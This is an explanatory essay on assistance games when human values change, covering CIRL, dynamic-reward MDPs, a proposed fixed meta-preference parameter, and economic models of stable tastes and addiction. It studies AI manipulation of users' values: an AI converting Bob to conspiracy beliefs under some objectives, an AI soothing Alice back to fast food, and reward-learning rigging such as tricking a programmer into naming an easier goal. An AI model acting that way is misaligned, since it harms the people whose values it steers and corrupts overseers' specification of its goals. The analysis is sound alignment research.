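# Modeling preference change as a fixed higher-order reward parameter

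## Assistance games and people whose values change

An assistance game is a mathematical model of an AI system that helps a person. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. The AI starts with a guess and improves it by watching what the person does. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, use the model to study how a machine could serve a goal that nobody has written down. In the standard model, the person's goal stays the same throughout the game. But people's values change, sometimes because of the assistant. One proposal keeps a fixed quantity in the model but uses it to describe how the person's values should develop over time.

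### How the game works

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice in AI, to which an assistance game adds a second player. A state s describes the world at a given moment. At each step t the person takes an action h_t and the AI takes an action a_t, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and on both actions. Both players then receive the reward

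R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ).

The reward parameter θ determines what counts as good. For someone ordering dinner, it might set how much health matters compared with taste. The person sees θ at the start, but the AI has only a prior, a probability for each possible value of θ. Both players try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

To learn from the person's actions, the AI needs some account of how θ shows in them. This is the person's policy π(h | s, θ), the probability that someone with parameter θ takes action h in state s. A common choice makes the person noisily rational:

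π(h | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, h; θ)).

Here Q is the total reward that the person can expect after taking h, and β says how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she comes close to never making a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use this form for a person who acts as if no robot were there. Once the AI has seen h, it updates by Bayes' rule:

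P(θ | h) ∝ π(h | s, θ) P(θ).

Suppose the choice is between a salad and a burger, and θ has only two possible values, "health" and "taste". Under "health" the salad is worth 1 and the burger 0; under "taste" it is the other way round. With β at about 1.39, the person picks the dish she values more 80% of the time. The AI begins at even odds, and she orders the salad. The probability of "health" is now

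(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

A second salad takes it to 0.94. If she then orders a burger, it falls back to 0.8.

The order of the three meals makes no difference here. A burger followed by two salads would also leave the AI at 0.8, because θ is held fixed and each meal is a noisy reading of it. The AI can treat a late burger as a mistake or as a reason to correct its estimate, but it cannot represent the person changing their mind.

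### Where the model came from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that can see a person's actions but not her goal, such as the dish she wants to cook or the folder she wants to open. The paper calls this model a hidden-goal Markov decision process and tests it in two simple computer games and a program that offers shortcuts through a user's folders. The model treats the person's policy as part of the environment, which the assistant has to predict. Her goal can change at the start of an episode but stays fixed until the episode ends.

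*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a player in a game with the robot. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, and it normally assumes that the person behaves as she would if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version, she knows that the robot is learning from her and can choose her actions accordingly. The formal definition lists θ among the "static reward parameters", which only the human observes. The two players also have an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

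An example from the same paper shows why it matters that the person is a player. She makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she thought only about her own turn. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 now to influence the robot's estimate of θ, and in the optimal solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Because she acts partly to teach the robot, a robot that treats her choice as a plain expression of preference will misjudge what she values.

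A robot can misjudge what a person wants in a way that she cannot correct. In a block-building game that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyze, the person wants one of two shapes. Suppose the robot assumes she acts as if alone and initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two-thirds. If the shape she wants is the harder one to signal, no move she makes will stop the robot from building the other. A robot that treats her moves as deliberate signals avoids this problem.

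For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft in which θ is a complete plan of a house, with about 10^400 possible plans. With the assistant's help, a simulated builder needed 158 actions per episode instead of 200 and finished 80% of the house instead of 71%. As in earlier work, the person's goal is assumed to be fixed, so the game picks a house at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end.

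Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, go further and allow a different θ in every round, but their model fixes the sequence before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. That fits a person whose tastes drift on their own. For the harder setting, in which an adversary picks each new preference in response to earlier rounds, they prove fundamental limits on how well the players can learn.

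How reasonable it is to assume a fixed θ depends on what θ stands for. Hadfield-Menell gave two readings when he discussed the model with Daniel Filan, host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast. θ might be something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense. Treating θ as static is then reasonable, but its link to behavior may be incredibly complicated, and it is doubtful that the person knows θ at the start. Or θ might be closer to how the person feels from day to day. The usual assumptions about behavior are then more reasonable, but the assumption that θ never changes is "just wrong". In later work, he and his coauthors let the person discover θ gradually, the way a child finds out whether she likes tea. This relaxes the assumption that the person knows θ at the start, but θ is still fixed.

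### Alice's two requests

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case that a fixed θ handles badly. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any unhealthy food she asks for in future. Later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food.

An assistant built like the one in the salad example would lower its estimate of how much Alice cares about health and carry on. But she may have meant both requests. Her first request was evidence about her taste in food, but it was also a commitment choice, one that restricts her own later choices, and she made it because she expected to want something else later. Whether the assistant should now obey her depends on whether the earlier or the later Alice has authority over the other, and more data about a constant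 θ can't help answer that.

The assistant may also have caused the change. Carroll and colleagues continue the story with an assistant that was trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she goes back to fast food. She ends up content and approves of what the assistant did, though at the start of the story she might have been horrified and called it manipulation.

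### A model in which values can change

To describe such cases Carroll and colleagues define the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. Write v_t for the person's first-order values at time t, that is, what she wants or approves of at that time. A DR-MDP then has five parts:

- a set of states s;
- a set of possible values v;
- a set of actions a for the AI;
- a transition function T(s_{t+1}, v_{t+1} | s_t, v_t, a_t), which gives the probability of the next state and the next values together;
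- a reward function R_v(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) for each v.

The transition function allows the AI's actions to influence what the person values next. Each v has its own reward function, so any step can be scored by any values, including values the person did not hold at the time. For example, Alice's fast food can be scored by the values she had when she first spoke to the assistant.

Carroll and colleagues understand v broadly, as a "cognitive state" that includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. In practice, R_v is whatever a good reward-learning method would produce when applied to the person in that state. A false belief or a bad mood can therefore show up as a change of values, unless the method separates beliefs and moods from values.

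Carroll and colleagues' model is simpler than an assistance game in that it treats all the reward functions, and how the person moves between them, as known. The AI has nothing to infer, yet what it should do can still be unclear. They therefore conclude that the difficulty comes from preference change itself and would remain even if the AI knew the person's preferences perfectly.

Their simplest example concerns a man called Bob and an AI that can show him conspiracy content. There is only one state of the world, and Bob has either his natural values or influenced ones. If the AI shows him the content, he has the influenced values at the next step. If it does nothing, he has his natural values at the next step. The scores are these:

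| | AI does nothing | AI shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's natural values | 10 | −100 |
| By Bob's influenced values | −100 | 100 |

The same four numbers appear in a companion example about an AI personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

With his natural values, Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but with the influenced values he wants it always to do so, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best by both standards, and Carroll and colleagues call such problems normatively ambiguous. Recommending a policy requires an objective over histories, U(ξ), which scores a complete history ξ of states, actions and the values the person held. Different objectives lead to different recommendations for Bob.

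### The proposed repair

In a DR-MDP the designer of the AI picks U. The proposed repair treats U as something that belongs to the person and that the AI has to learn. Alice's values at any moment are one thing. She may also have a view about which values to have and about how they may properly change, and such a view is a meta-preference. Let a higher-order parameter φ encode it, and let the reward that she and the assistant share be

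U_φ(ξ) = U(s_0, …, s_T; v_0, …, v_T; a_0, …, a_T; φ), with φ fixed,

where the actions now include hers as well as the assistant's. The sequence v_0, …, v_T is her value trajectory. It has become part of what happens in the game, next to the states, and φ has taken the place of θ. Alice knows φ, the assistant has a prior over it and updates on what she does, and neither of them can change it.

The formula does not specify which histories are better under φ. Under one possible φ, the best histories are those in which Alice goes on caring about her health, and the worst are those in which the assistant talked her out of it, however content she is at the end. An assistant sure of this φ would refuse to order the fast food. Another φ gives full weight to whatever Alice wants at the time, as long as the assistant didn't push her into wanting it. An assistant sure of this second φ would place the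 order if Alice had changed her mind on her own. Both of Alice's requests are compatible with either φ.

Carroll and colleagues come close to this idea when they list their model's limits. Its reward functions can only indirectly express a preference about being influenced. They suggest that it may help to let reward functions score the change from one set of values to another, because this could capture more clearly what makes an influence legitimate and what respects a person's autonomy. This is mathematically possible, since a problem with changing rewards can always be rewritten as one with a static reward once someone has chosen U.

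Three questions remain. Does a person really have a stable ranking of the ways her values might develop, as φ assumes? Can the assistant infer that ranking from her behavior, when she always acts on the values she has at the time? And does this approach merely shift the problem to whoever specifies the possible φ and the prior over them, who must still decide which of Alice's two requests should count?

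## The case for one fixed parameter over histories of values

A defender of the repair agrees that Alice's values change, but argues that these changes are events in the game, which one fixed reward parameter can score along with everything else that happens. The case for this rests on a theorem, the behavior of the resulting game, and economists' experience with a similar idea.

### Rewriting a changing reward as a fixed one

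Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any objective U(ξ), there is an ordinary Markov decision process with a single fixed reward function in which exactly the same policies are optimal.

The proof builds that process. Each of its states is the whole history so far:

ṡ_t = (s_0, v_0, a_0, …, s_t, v_t).

When the AI takes an action a_t, the old transition function supplies the next state and the next values, and the new process adds all three to the end of the list. The reward is zero until the last step T, when the whole score arrives at once:

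R(ṡ_t, a_t) = 0 for t < T, and R(ṡ_T, a_T) = U(ξ).

At the last step ṡ_T and a_T together make up the complete history, so the reward function has everything it needs to compute U. A given policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both problems, and its expected total reward in the new process is

Σ_ξ P(ξ | π) U(ξ),

which is its expected score in the old one. Since every policy gets the same score in both, the best policies are the same too. A discount factor would shrink all the final payments equally and leave the ranking of policies alone.

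The proof places no restriction on U, so U could score tonight's dinner by the values Alice held ten years ago, or reward only changes of mind that took her longer than a week. Whatever φ contains, U_φ is one such function, so the theorem covers the repair.

The cost is a much larger state space. Bob's example has one state of the world and two possible sets of values, but the number of possible histories doubles with every action, and after 30 actions there are more than a billion. Often a shorter record is enough. Carroll and colleagues give the case of an objective that scores each step by the values the person holds at that step:

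U(ξ) = Σ_t R_{v_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The pair (s_t, v_t) is enough here because it determines both the current reward function and the probabilities of what happens next. They leave the general question open, but common cases are easy to work out. The record must contain s_t and v_t, plus anything from the past that still affects how later events are scored. Judging everything by Alice's original values also requires v_0. One φ from the previous section gives full weight to her current wishes unless the assistant pushed her into them, so it needs an extra entry recording whether the assistant did. An objective that judges the whole history by her final values needs a running total for each set of values she might end up with.

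A fixed reward can still be bad. Suppose Bob starts with his natural values, the AI acts three times, and the objective scores each step by his values at the time. Doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy content every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the optimal policy is to convert him. The rewritten problem has a constant reward function over pairs (s, v), but its optimal policy is the same. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the theorem doesn't help anyone choose U.

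It also covers only standards that give each history a score. Another rule they consider allows only policies under which every value trajectory is as likely as it would be without the AI, then picks the one that best satisfies the person's values at each step. This rule constrains probabilities across many histories, and in general no score for single histories can reproduce it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise keeps meta-preferences out of the reward. The system it describes has to estimate the person's true well-being and tries to increase it over a trajectory, while meta-preferences limit how far the system may change her preferences and beliefs. A defender of φ can reproduce a ban on particular events by giving a very low score to any history that contains them, but a limit on how likely an event may become is harder to reproduce.

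### A game in which φ is the unknown

The theorem concerns an AI that knows U. To get an assistance game, make φ the thing that the AI doesn't know. States and first-order values work as they do in a DR-MDP, except that Alice now acts too, so the transition probabilities become

P(s_{t+1}, v_{t+1} | s_t, v_t, h_t, a_t).

The assistant starts with a prior P(φ), and both players try to maximize U_φ(ξ). Alice's policy, which in the ordinary game depends on the state and θ, becomes π(h | s, v, φ), where s includes any record of the past that U_φ requires. For example, v may lead her to ask for a burger, while φ may have led her to tell the assistant last month not to buy her one.

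The assistant has one preference to infer, φ. In the model, Alice's current appetite for burgers is like her blood pressure. The assistant can measure, predict and alter it, and φ determines whether altering it would be good. The assistant's influence on the next v also distinguishes this game from the one Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study.

If the assistant can't observe v directly, it has to keep a joint belief b_t(v, φ) about both. After seeing Alice's action and the next state, it updates to

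b_{t+1}(v′, φ) ∝ Σ_v b_t(v, φ) π(h_t | s_t, v, φ) P(s_{t+1}, v′ | s_t, v, h_t, a_t).

The policy term is the probability that Alice acted as she did, given v and φ. The transition term allows v to change to v′, but no term allows φ to change.

In the earlier example of salads and burgers, a constant θ left the assistant 80% sure that the person valued health after two salads and a burger, regardless of the order of the meals. If her values can instead switch between "health" and "taste" with a 10% chance after each meal, and the choice probabilities stay the same, the order matters. The probability that she now values health is 0.56 if the burger comes last and 0.84 if it comes first, because the assistant can treat a late burger as a possible change in her values as well as a possible slip.

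The assistant learns mostly about v from Alice's meals, and more about φ from a commitment choice such as her first request. Suppose φ gives priority either to her lasting concern for health or to whatever she wants at the time. While she cares about her health, suppose she would make this request with probability 0.6 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Starting from even odds, the request raises the probability of the first case to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. When she later asks for fast food, the assistant doesn't have to conclude that one of her requests was a mistake, because her values may have changed while φ stayed the same.

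The 0.6 and the 0.1 are assumptions about how people with each φ behave, and the inference is only as good as those assumptions. The forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences is of little use without a way to update it, so the AI needs a joint prior over what people want and how they act. The same requirement applies when the unknown is φ rather than θ.

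*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives a reason to treat φ, rather than θ, as constant. Meta-preferences can change, but they are more stable than ordinary preferences, which can shift from one moment to the next. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat now without changing their preference for being healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that preference. If this is right, a constant φ is still an approximation, but a better one than a constant θ, especially over the weeks or months that someone might use one assistant.

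The same paper distinguishes two attitudes that can both be called "meta-preferences". A person may disapprove of a guilty pleasure and still not want to lose it in future. A ranking of whole histories can represent both attitudes, because it can count both the pleasure and a future without it against a history.

φ could also contain views about how values ought to change. Many accounts of a person's real interests appeal to what she would want after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that these conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Under a φ that contained them, a history in which Alice thinks the matter over and stops worrying about her diet could rank above one in which the assistant wears her down, even if she eats the same meals in both.

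In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of Carroll's coauthors, takes preferences to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. That can include her own future values. According to the book review *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, Russell also asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to switch to preferring B. With φ in the model, such a switch can make sense. Alice may prefer burgers to salads tonight, while φ ranks the histories in which she comes to prefer salads above those in which she never does.

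### Why the assistant cannot steer its beliefs about φ

An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may have an incentive to learn whichever goal is easiest to achieve. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a child who asks a parent what career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. The child would score 10 points by becoming a banker if the goal were banking, but only 1 by becoming a doctor if the goal were medicine. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father is sure to say "doctor", the child can secure the higher-scoring goal by asking the mother. This is rigging, which means steering a learning process so that it predictably reaches a conclusion that suits the learner.

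Rigging can lead to choices that are bad by every standard under consideration. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point. A would-be banker then scores 10 by asking the father and 9 by asking the mother, and a would-be doctor scores 1 and 0, so both do better to ask the father. But a child who wants the highest score on whatever goal it adopts will still ask the mother, because it then scores 9 as a banker, whereas asking the father would give it 1 as a doctor.

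An assistant in the game with φ cannot do this with its beliefs about φ. Let o stand for everything it observes during the game and π for the policy it follows. Bayes' rule gives

P(φ | o, π) = P(φ) P(o | φ, π) / P(o | π).

To find the posterior that the assistant should expect before it starts, weight each possible posterior by the probability of the observations that lead to it:

Σ_o P(o | π) P(φ | o, π) = P(φ) Σ_o P(o | φ, π) = P(φ).

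The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1. The derivation's only assumption about the game is that the probability of φ at the start does not depend on π, which is true because no action can affect φ. The same argument works from any later point in the game, with the assistant's belief at that point replacing the prior. The assistant can expect to become more certain about φ, but not more certain of any particular answer.

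Suppose the assistant's job would be easier if φ deferred to Alice's current wishes. It initially considers that φ and one that protects her health equally likely, and it can ask her whether to order the fast food. She says yes to a neutral question with probability 0.8 if φ defers to her current wishes and 0.2 if φ protects her health. A leading question raises these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8.

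| | Chance of a yes | Belief in the deferring φ after a yes | Belief in the deferring φ after a no | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Leading question | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The assistant gets many more yeses by asking the leading question, but it knows how it got them, so each yes is weak evidence and the assistant has worse evidence overall.

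The assistant's actions enter the transition probabilities, so the probability that Alice ends up with any particular first-order values v does depend on π. If the assistant's goal is to satisfy whatever she wants at the end, it can choose what she will want. A commenter on *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, a forum post about assistance games (formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL), could find only two ways to make a Bayesian agent manipulate its own learning. Either the designer dictates how the agent updates instead of giving it a model to reason with, or the model makes the user's preferences an effect of the AI's actions. The commenter thought nobody would do either, but anyone who models changing values and makes v the target does the second. The repair avoids this by making φ the target, while v remains an effect of the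 AI's actions.

The equation for the expected posterior is not quite enough on its own, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it earns a point when its own side loses. The swap doesn't change the odds of either goal, since the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory either way. But the agent has a good reason to make the swap, because losing on purpose is far easier than winning.

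Armstrong and colleagues therefore define two properties. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy does not change the reward function it should expect to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the agent is learning about something the environment has already settled, as when the child's parents are certain to agree and asking either of them reveals their view. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the chess game shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. The game with φ is uninfluenceable because φ is settled before the first move and nothing the assistant does can change it.

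Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, has made the corresponding claim about assistance games in general, which the forum post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes and replies to. Shah argues that such a game has, by construction, a true reward function that is unknown to the AI. An optimal policy must therefore treat observations as evidence about that function, and a policy that rigs the learning process cannot be optimal. He contrasts this with a two-part system in which an estimator infers the reward by a fixed rule and a controller chooses actions to score well on the estimate. The controller may discover information that the estimator lacks and use it to manipulate the estimate. In an assistance game, the AI instead maximizes expected reward under the prior, so there is no separate estimator to manipulate.

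Shah claims only that an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig the learning relative to that game's own prior. He says a bad prior or a bad update rule can still lead to bad behavior. In an example from the same discussion, an AI starts at even odds between "cake" and "death" as the thing people want, and adopts whichever one its programmer names. This resembles updating a prior, but if death is easier to produce, the AI has a reason to trick or bribe the programmer into saying "death". The derivation above does not cover such an AI, because the AI has no model of why the programmer says one word or the other. Shah also agrees that it would probably be unsafe to consider every possible reward function while assuming that people are rational.

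Someone who can't stand strawberries might come to love them after trying them a few times, and it seems fine for an AI to gently talk her into doing so. It would not be fine for an AI to force heroin on someone who would afterwards ask for more. Shah also concedes that assistance games don't come close to distinguishing these cases. He explains that the standard game cannot even represent a person who doesn't want heroin at the start of an episode but wants it later.

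The game with φ can represent Alice's craving as a change in v, and φ can rank the history with the forced injection far below the history with the strawberries. This improves on the standard game, but the assistant still has to learn a φ that correctly separates acceptable changes in her values from unacceptable ones. If it becomes convinced of a φ that ranks manipulation highly, it can manipulate Alice's values without ever rigging its beliefs.

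### Stable tastes in economics

Stigler and Becker (1977) propose a version of this repair for economics in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They suggest that economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as stable over time and the same for everyone. When people's behavior changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes and never explain it by a change in tastes.

What makes this workable is a distinction between what people buy and what they enjoy. In the model, a household gets no utility from a concert ticket as such. It combines market goods with its own time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, and its fixed utility function ranges over these. One such commodity is the appreciation of music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. To explain this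 without a change of taste, Stigler and Becker write

U = U(M, Z), M_j = M(t_j, S_j), S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j).

M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. The appreciation a listener produces in period j depends on the time t_j she spends listening and on her musical skill S_j. This skill is a form of "consumption capital", which she has built up through past listening and through her education E_j. What one more unit of appreciation really costs her is its shadow price:

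π_j = w / MP_j − A_j.

Here w is her hourly wage, which she gives up for each hour she listens, and MP_j is the extra appreciation that another hour produces. A_j is the value of the time she will save later because listening now makes her a better listener.

Someone who earns $20 an hour gives up $20 to spend an hour on music. As a beginner, she gets one unit of appreciation from that hour, and the practice saves her $6 worth of time later, so the unit costs her $14. Years later, an hour yields four units, so each takes $5 worth of her time. The practice is now worth only $1 per unit, so a unit costs her $4. She consumes more musical appreciation because it has become cheaper for her, while U has stayed the same.

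For a harmful addiction, the sign of A_j flips. Using heroin now reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria then takes more heroin and costs more. He has less euphoria but may take more heroin. If a dose that used to give him ten units of euphoria now gives five, and he cuts back from ten units to eight, he needs 1.6 doses instead of one.

In the game's terms, the fixed U corresponds to φ and consumption capital to v. A person's actions change her consumption capital, which then helps determine what she does next. Consumption capital is also a short record of the kind described earlier. Marshall's listener doesn't need to remember every concert she has been to, because S_j sums up their effect.

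Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turn this into a model of a whole life. At each moment the person gets utility u from an addictive good c, from other goods y and from the stock S that her past consumption has left behind. She chooses a plan that maximizes

∫ e^{−σt} u[y(t), c(t), S(t)] dt, where dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t) − h[D(t)].

The integral runs over her lifetime. σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, and δ is the rate at which the effects of past consumption wear off. D is what she spends on changing the stock, for example to get rid of it faster. The integral assigns a single score to a complete history of consumption and acquired habit, so it is an objective over histories in the sense used here.

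Becker and Murphy call someone potentially addicted if consuming more today leads her to consume more later. In their model this happens when

(σ + 2δ) α_cs > −α_ss.

The coefficient α_cs measures how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of another unit, and −α_ss measures how quickly the harm from adding to the stock rises as the stock grows. Someone who cares little about the future has a high σ and so meets the condition more easily.

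When the effect is strong enough, the model produces a tipping point S*. In the simplest version, the stock follows dS/dt = λ(S − S*), with λ greater than zero. If S* is 10 and λ is 0.1, a person who starts at 11 moves further above the tipping point, and the gap doubles about every seven periods. A person who starts at 9 moves down toward abstinence, though both can have exactly the same utility function. This supports the case for φ, because one fixed objective is compatible with two very different lives. The theory also makes testable predictions, such as that people respond more to a permanent change in the price of an addictive good than to a temporary one. *Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) divides the stock into personal capital, which comes from a person's own past experiences, and social capital, which comes from the influence of other people.

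Stigler and Becker's argument gives the repair only limited support. They say that their thesis cannot be proved directly and that economists should judge it by its usefulness. They do not claim to have found stable tastes in people's minds. A representation can help predict cigarette sales without describing anything an assistant ought to promote, and critics of φ complain that such a representation can be made to fit any behavior.

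Their treatment of influence is also a poor guide for an assistant. They argue that advertising leaves tastes unchanged and instead changes what consumers believe, correctly or not, about how much of a commodity they get from a product. This change in belief lowers the commodity's price as the consumer sees it, so true and false advertisements work the same way. They also conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had stopped him. An assistant built on this model would have no reason to refuse Alice anything, provided she foresaw the consequences.

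The economists' consumer does resemble Alice in one respect. Becker and Murphy's addict may spend money to reduce the stock that feeds her habit, and she spends more when the stock is larger. She is paying to change what she will want, and doing so maximizes her fixed utility function. But she would never ask an assistant to refuse her future requests. Her plan is consistent over time, so her later requests will serve the same lifetime objective she has now, and a refusal could only hinder it. Alice does make that request, because she expects her later choices to go against something she cares about now. The game with φ can represent this only if v can lead her to act against φ, and the economic models do not specify how often that happens or how an observer would recognize it.

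## The case that the hard choice has only been moved

Carroll and colleagues proved the theorem that a defender of φ relies on, but they draw the opposite lesson from it. The theorem starts from an objective U(ξ) that someone has already chosen. In their view, the problem is how to choose that objective, and calling it φ doesn't make the choice any easier.

### When a person's possible values disagree

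A choice of U matters most when the person's possible values recommend different things. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π optimal with respect to values v if it maximizes

EU_v(π) = E_π[Σ_t R_v(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

where the same v judges every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous, as Bob's is, if no single policy is optimal with respect to every v that the person could come to hold.

Suppose the AI acts five times in Bob's case. Under his natural values, doing nothing every time scores 5 × 10 = 50 and showing him conspiracy content every time scores 5 × (−100) = −500. Under his influenced values, doing nothing scores −500 and showing the content scores 500. Any mixture of the two actions scores in between, so each set of values has exactly one best policy, and the two policies are opposites.

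### Putting the values into the state

The simplest way to get a static reward is to treat Bob's values as part of the state and write one reward function for the enlarged state:

R(s_t, v_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, v_{t+1}).

But Bob's values can change during a step, and the step may score differently under the old values than under the new ones. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to understand the new function. It may be meant to evaluate the step by v_t, since those are the values Bob holds when the AI acts. In that case the designer has adopted one particular objective, which they call real-time reward, and has ignored v_{t+1} without giving a reason. Or the function may still be unspecified, so that it can express almost any objective but gives no reason to choose one over another.

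The repair with φ belongs to the second case. A defender would say this is deliberate, because the person supplies the answer and the AI learns it. This is a fair reply to the argument about states, and it changes the question from what the designer should choose to whether the person has a φ for the AI to learn.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a person's "true reward function", meaning what she would want the AI to optimize in aggregate across her different selves. It exists only if there is one correct U for her, and they suspect there isn't.

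Even if there is, they see only two ways to reach it. One is to infer it from people's inconsistent feedback. This requires an accurate account of how that feedback departs from what the person truly wants, and they say the usual account, the noisily rational model, is clearly wrong. The other is to put Alice in a condition in which her answers would be right. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought such an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but in practice nobody can put Alice in either condition.

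These reasons for doubt don't prove that φ can't be learned. The game with φ requires only that Alice's behavior carry some information about φ, not that she be omniscient, and an approximate φ might serve her well enough. Carroll and colleagues consider this possibility, but they know of no method that would keep improving the approximation until the remaining error no longer mattered.

### Eight things φ might contain

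Even if φ exists, the AI still needs some idea of what it might contain. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which closely resemble objectives in earlier work, and each is a candidate.

| Objective | How it judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the values the person holds at that step | Often makes it worthwhile to change her values into ones that are easier to satisfy |
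| Final reward | Every step by the values she ends up with | Permits any influence that she approves of afterwards |
| Initial reward | Every step by the values she started with | Can lock her into old values, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the values she would probably have held without the AI | Gives up on improving the natural course of her values, and can still reward influence |
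| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the AI may not alter the natural course of her values | Rules out helpful changes and may leave the AI with little to do |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by her current values | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of values that someone has declared correct | Someone has to declare it, and pursuing those values can still change them |
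| ParetoUD | Allows only policies that every reachable set of values finds at least as good as inaction, and picks an efficient one | Inaction may be the only such policy |

Six of these can be written as scores for a single history, if we treat myopia as an extremely steep discount on the future. Constrained real-time reward (the rule about value trajectories from the previous section) and ParetoUD can't.

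For Bob, starting from his natural values and running for five steps, three of the candidates give these totals:

| | AI always shows the content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Initial reward | 5 × (−100) = −500 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Final reward | 5 × 100 = 500 | 5 × 10 = 50 |

Doing nothing always scores 50, because Bob keeps his natural values throughout. The scores in the other column depend on which Bob does the scoring. Real-time reward favors conversion here, as it did over three steps, the fewest at which conversion scores higher than doing nothing. Final reward favors conversion even over one step, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100, while doing nothing would score only 10.

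Optimizing Bob's initial reward protects him here only because he starts with his natural values. If he started as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy under this objective would be to keep him one. If he later recovered his natural values, the AI would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Maximizing initial reward can also change a person's values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. The best policy by his initial values is to get him writing and keep him at it, even though every further step scores −10 by the values he then holds. The best policy is the same under natural shifts reward, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI.

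ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Its first condition, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, is

EU_v(π) ≥ EU_v(π_noop) for every reachable v,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. So no possible self may regard the AI as worse than having no AI at all. Doing nothing always meets the condition, and the second half of the rule picks a policy from among those that meet it, such that no other would be better for one self without being worse for another. None of the other seven objectives guarantees that every self does at least as well as it would without the AI.

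ParetoUD can permit real influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either. The case is normatively ambiguous because the future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to encourage either career. It allows no influence on Bob, because by his natural values inaction scores 50 and any plan that ever shows him the content scores less.

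*Constructive Alignment* concludes from such cases that a demand for robustness becomes trivial unless it is paired with a separate standard for evaluating changes in preferences. Taylor's case shows that this conclusion is slightly too strong, though Carroll and colleagues expect inaction to be the only permitted policy in many settings. Inaction can also be hard to define. For a social media feed, it might mean showing posts in the order they were written, showing posts at random, or having no feed at all.

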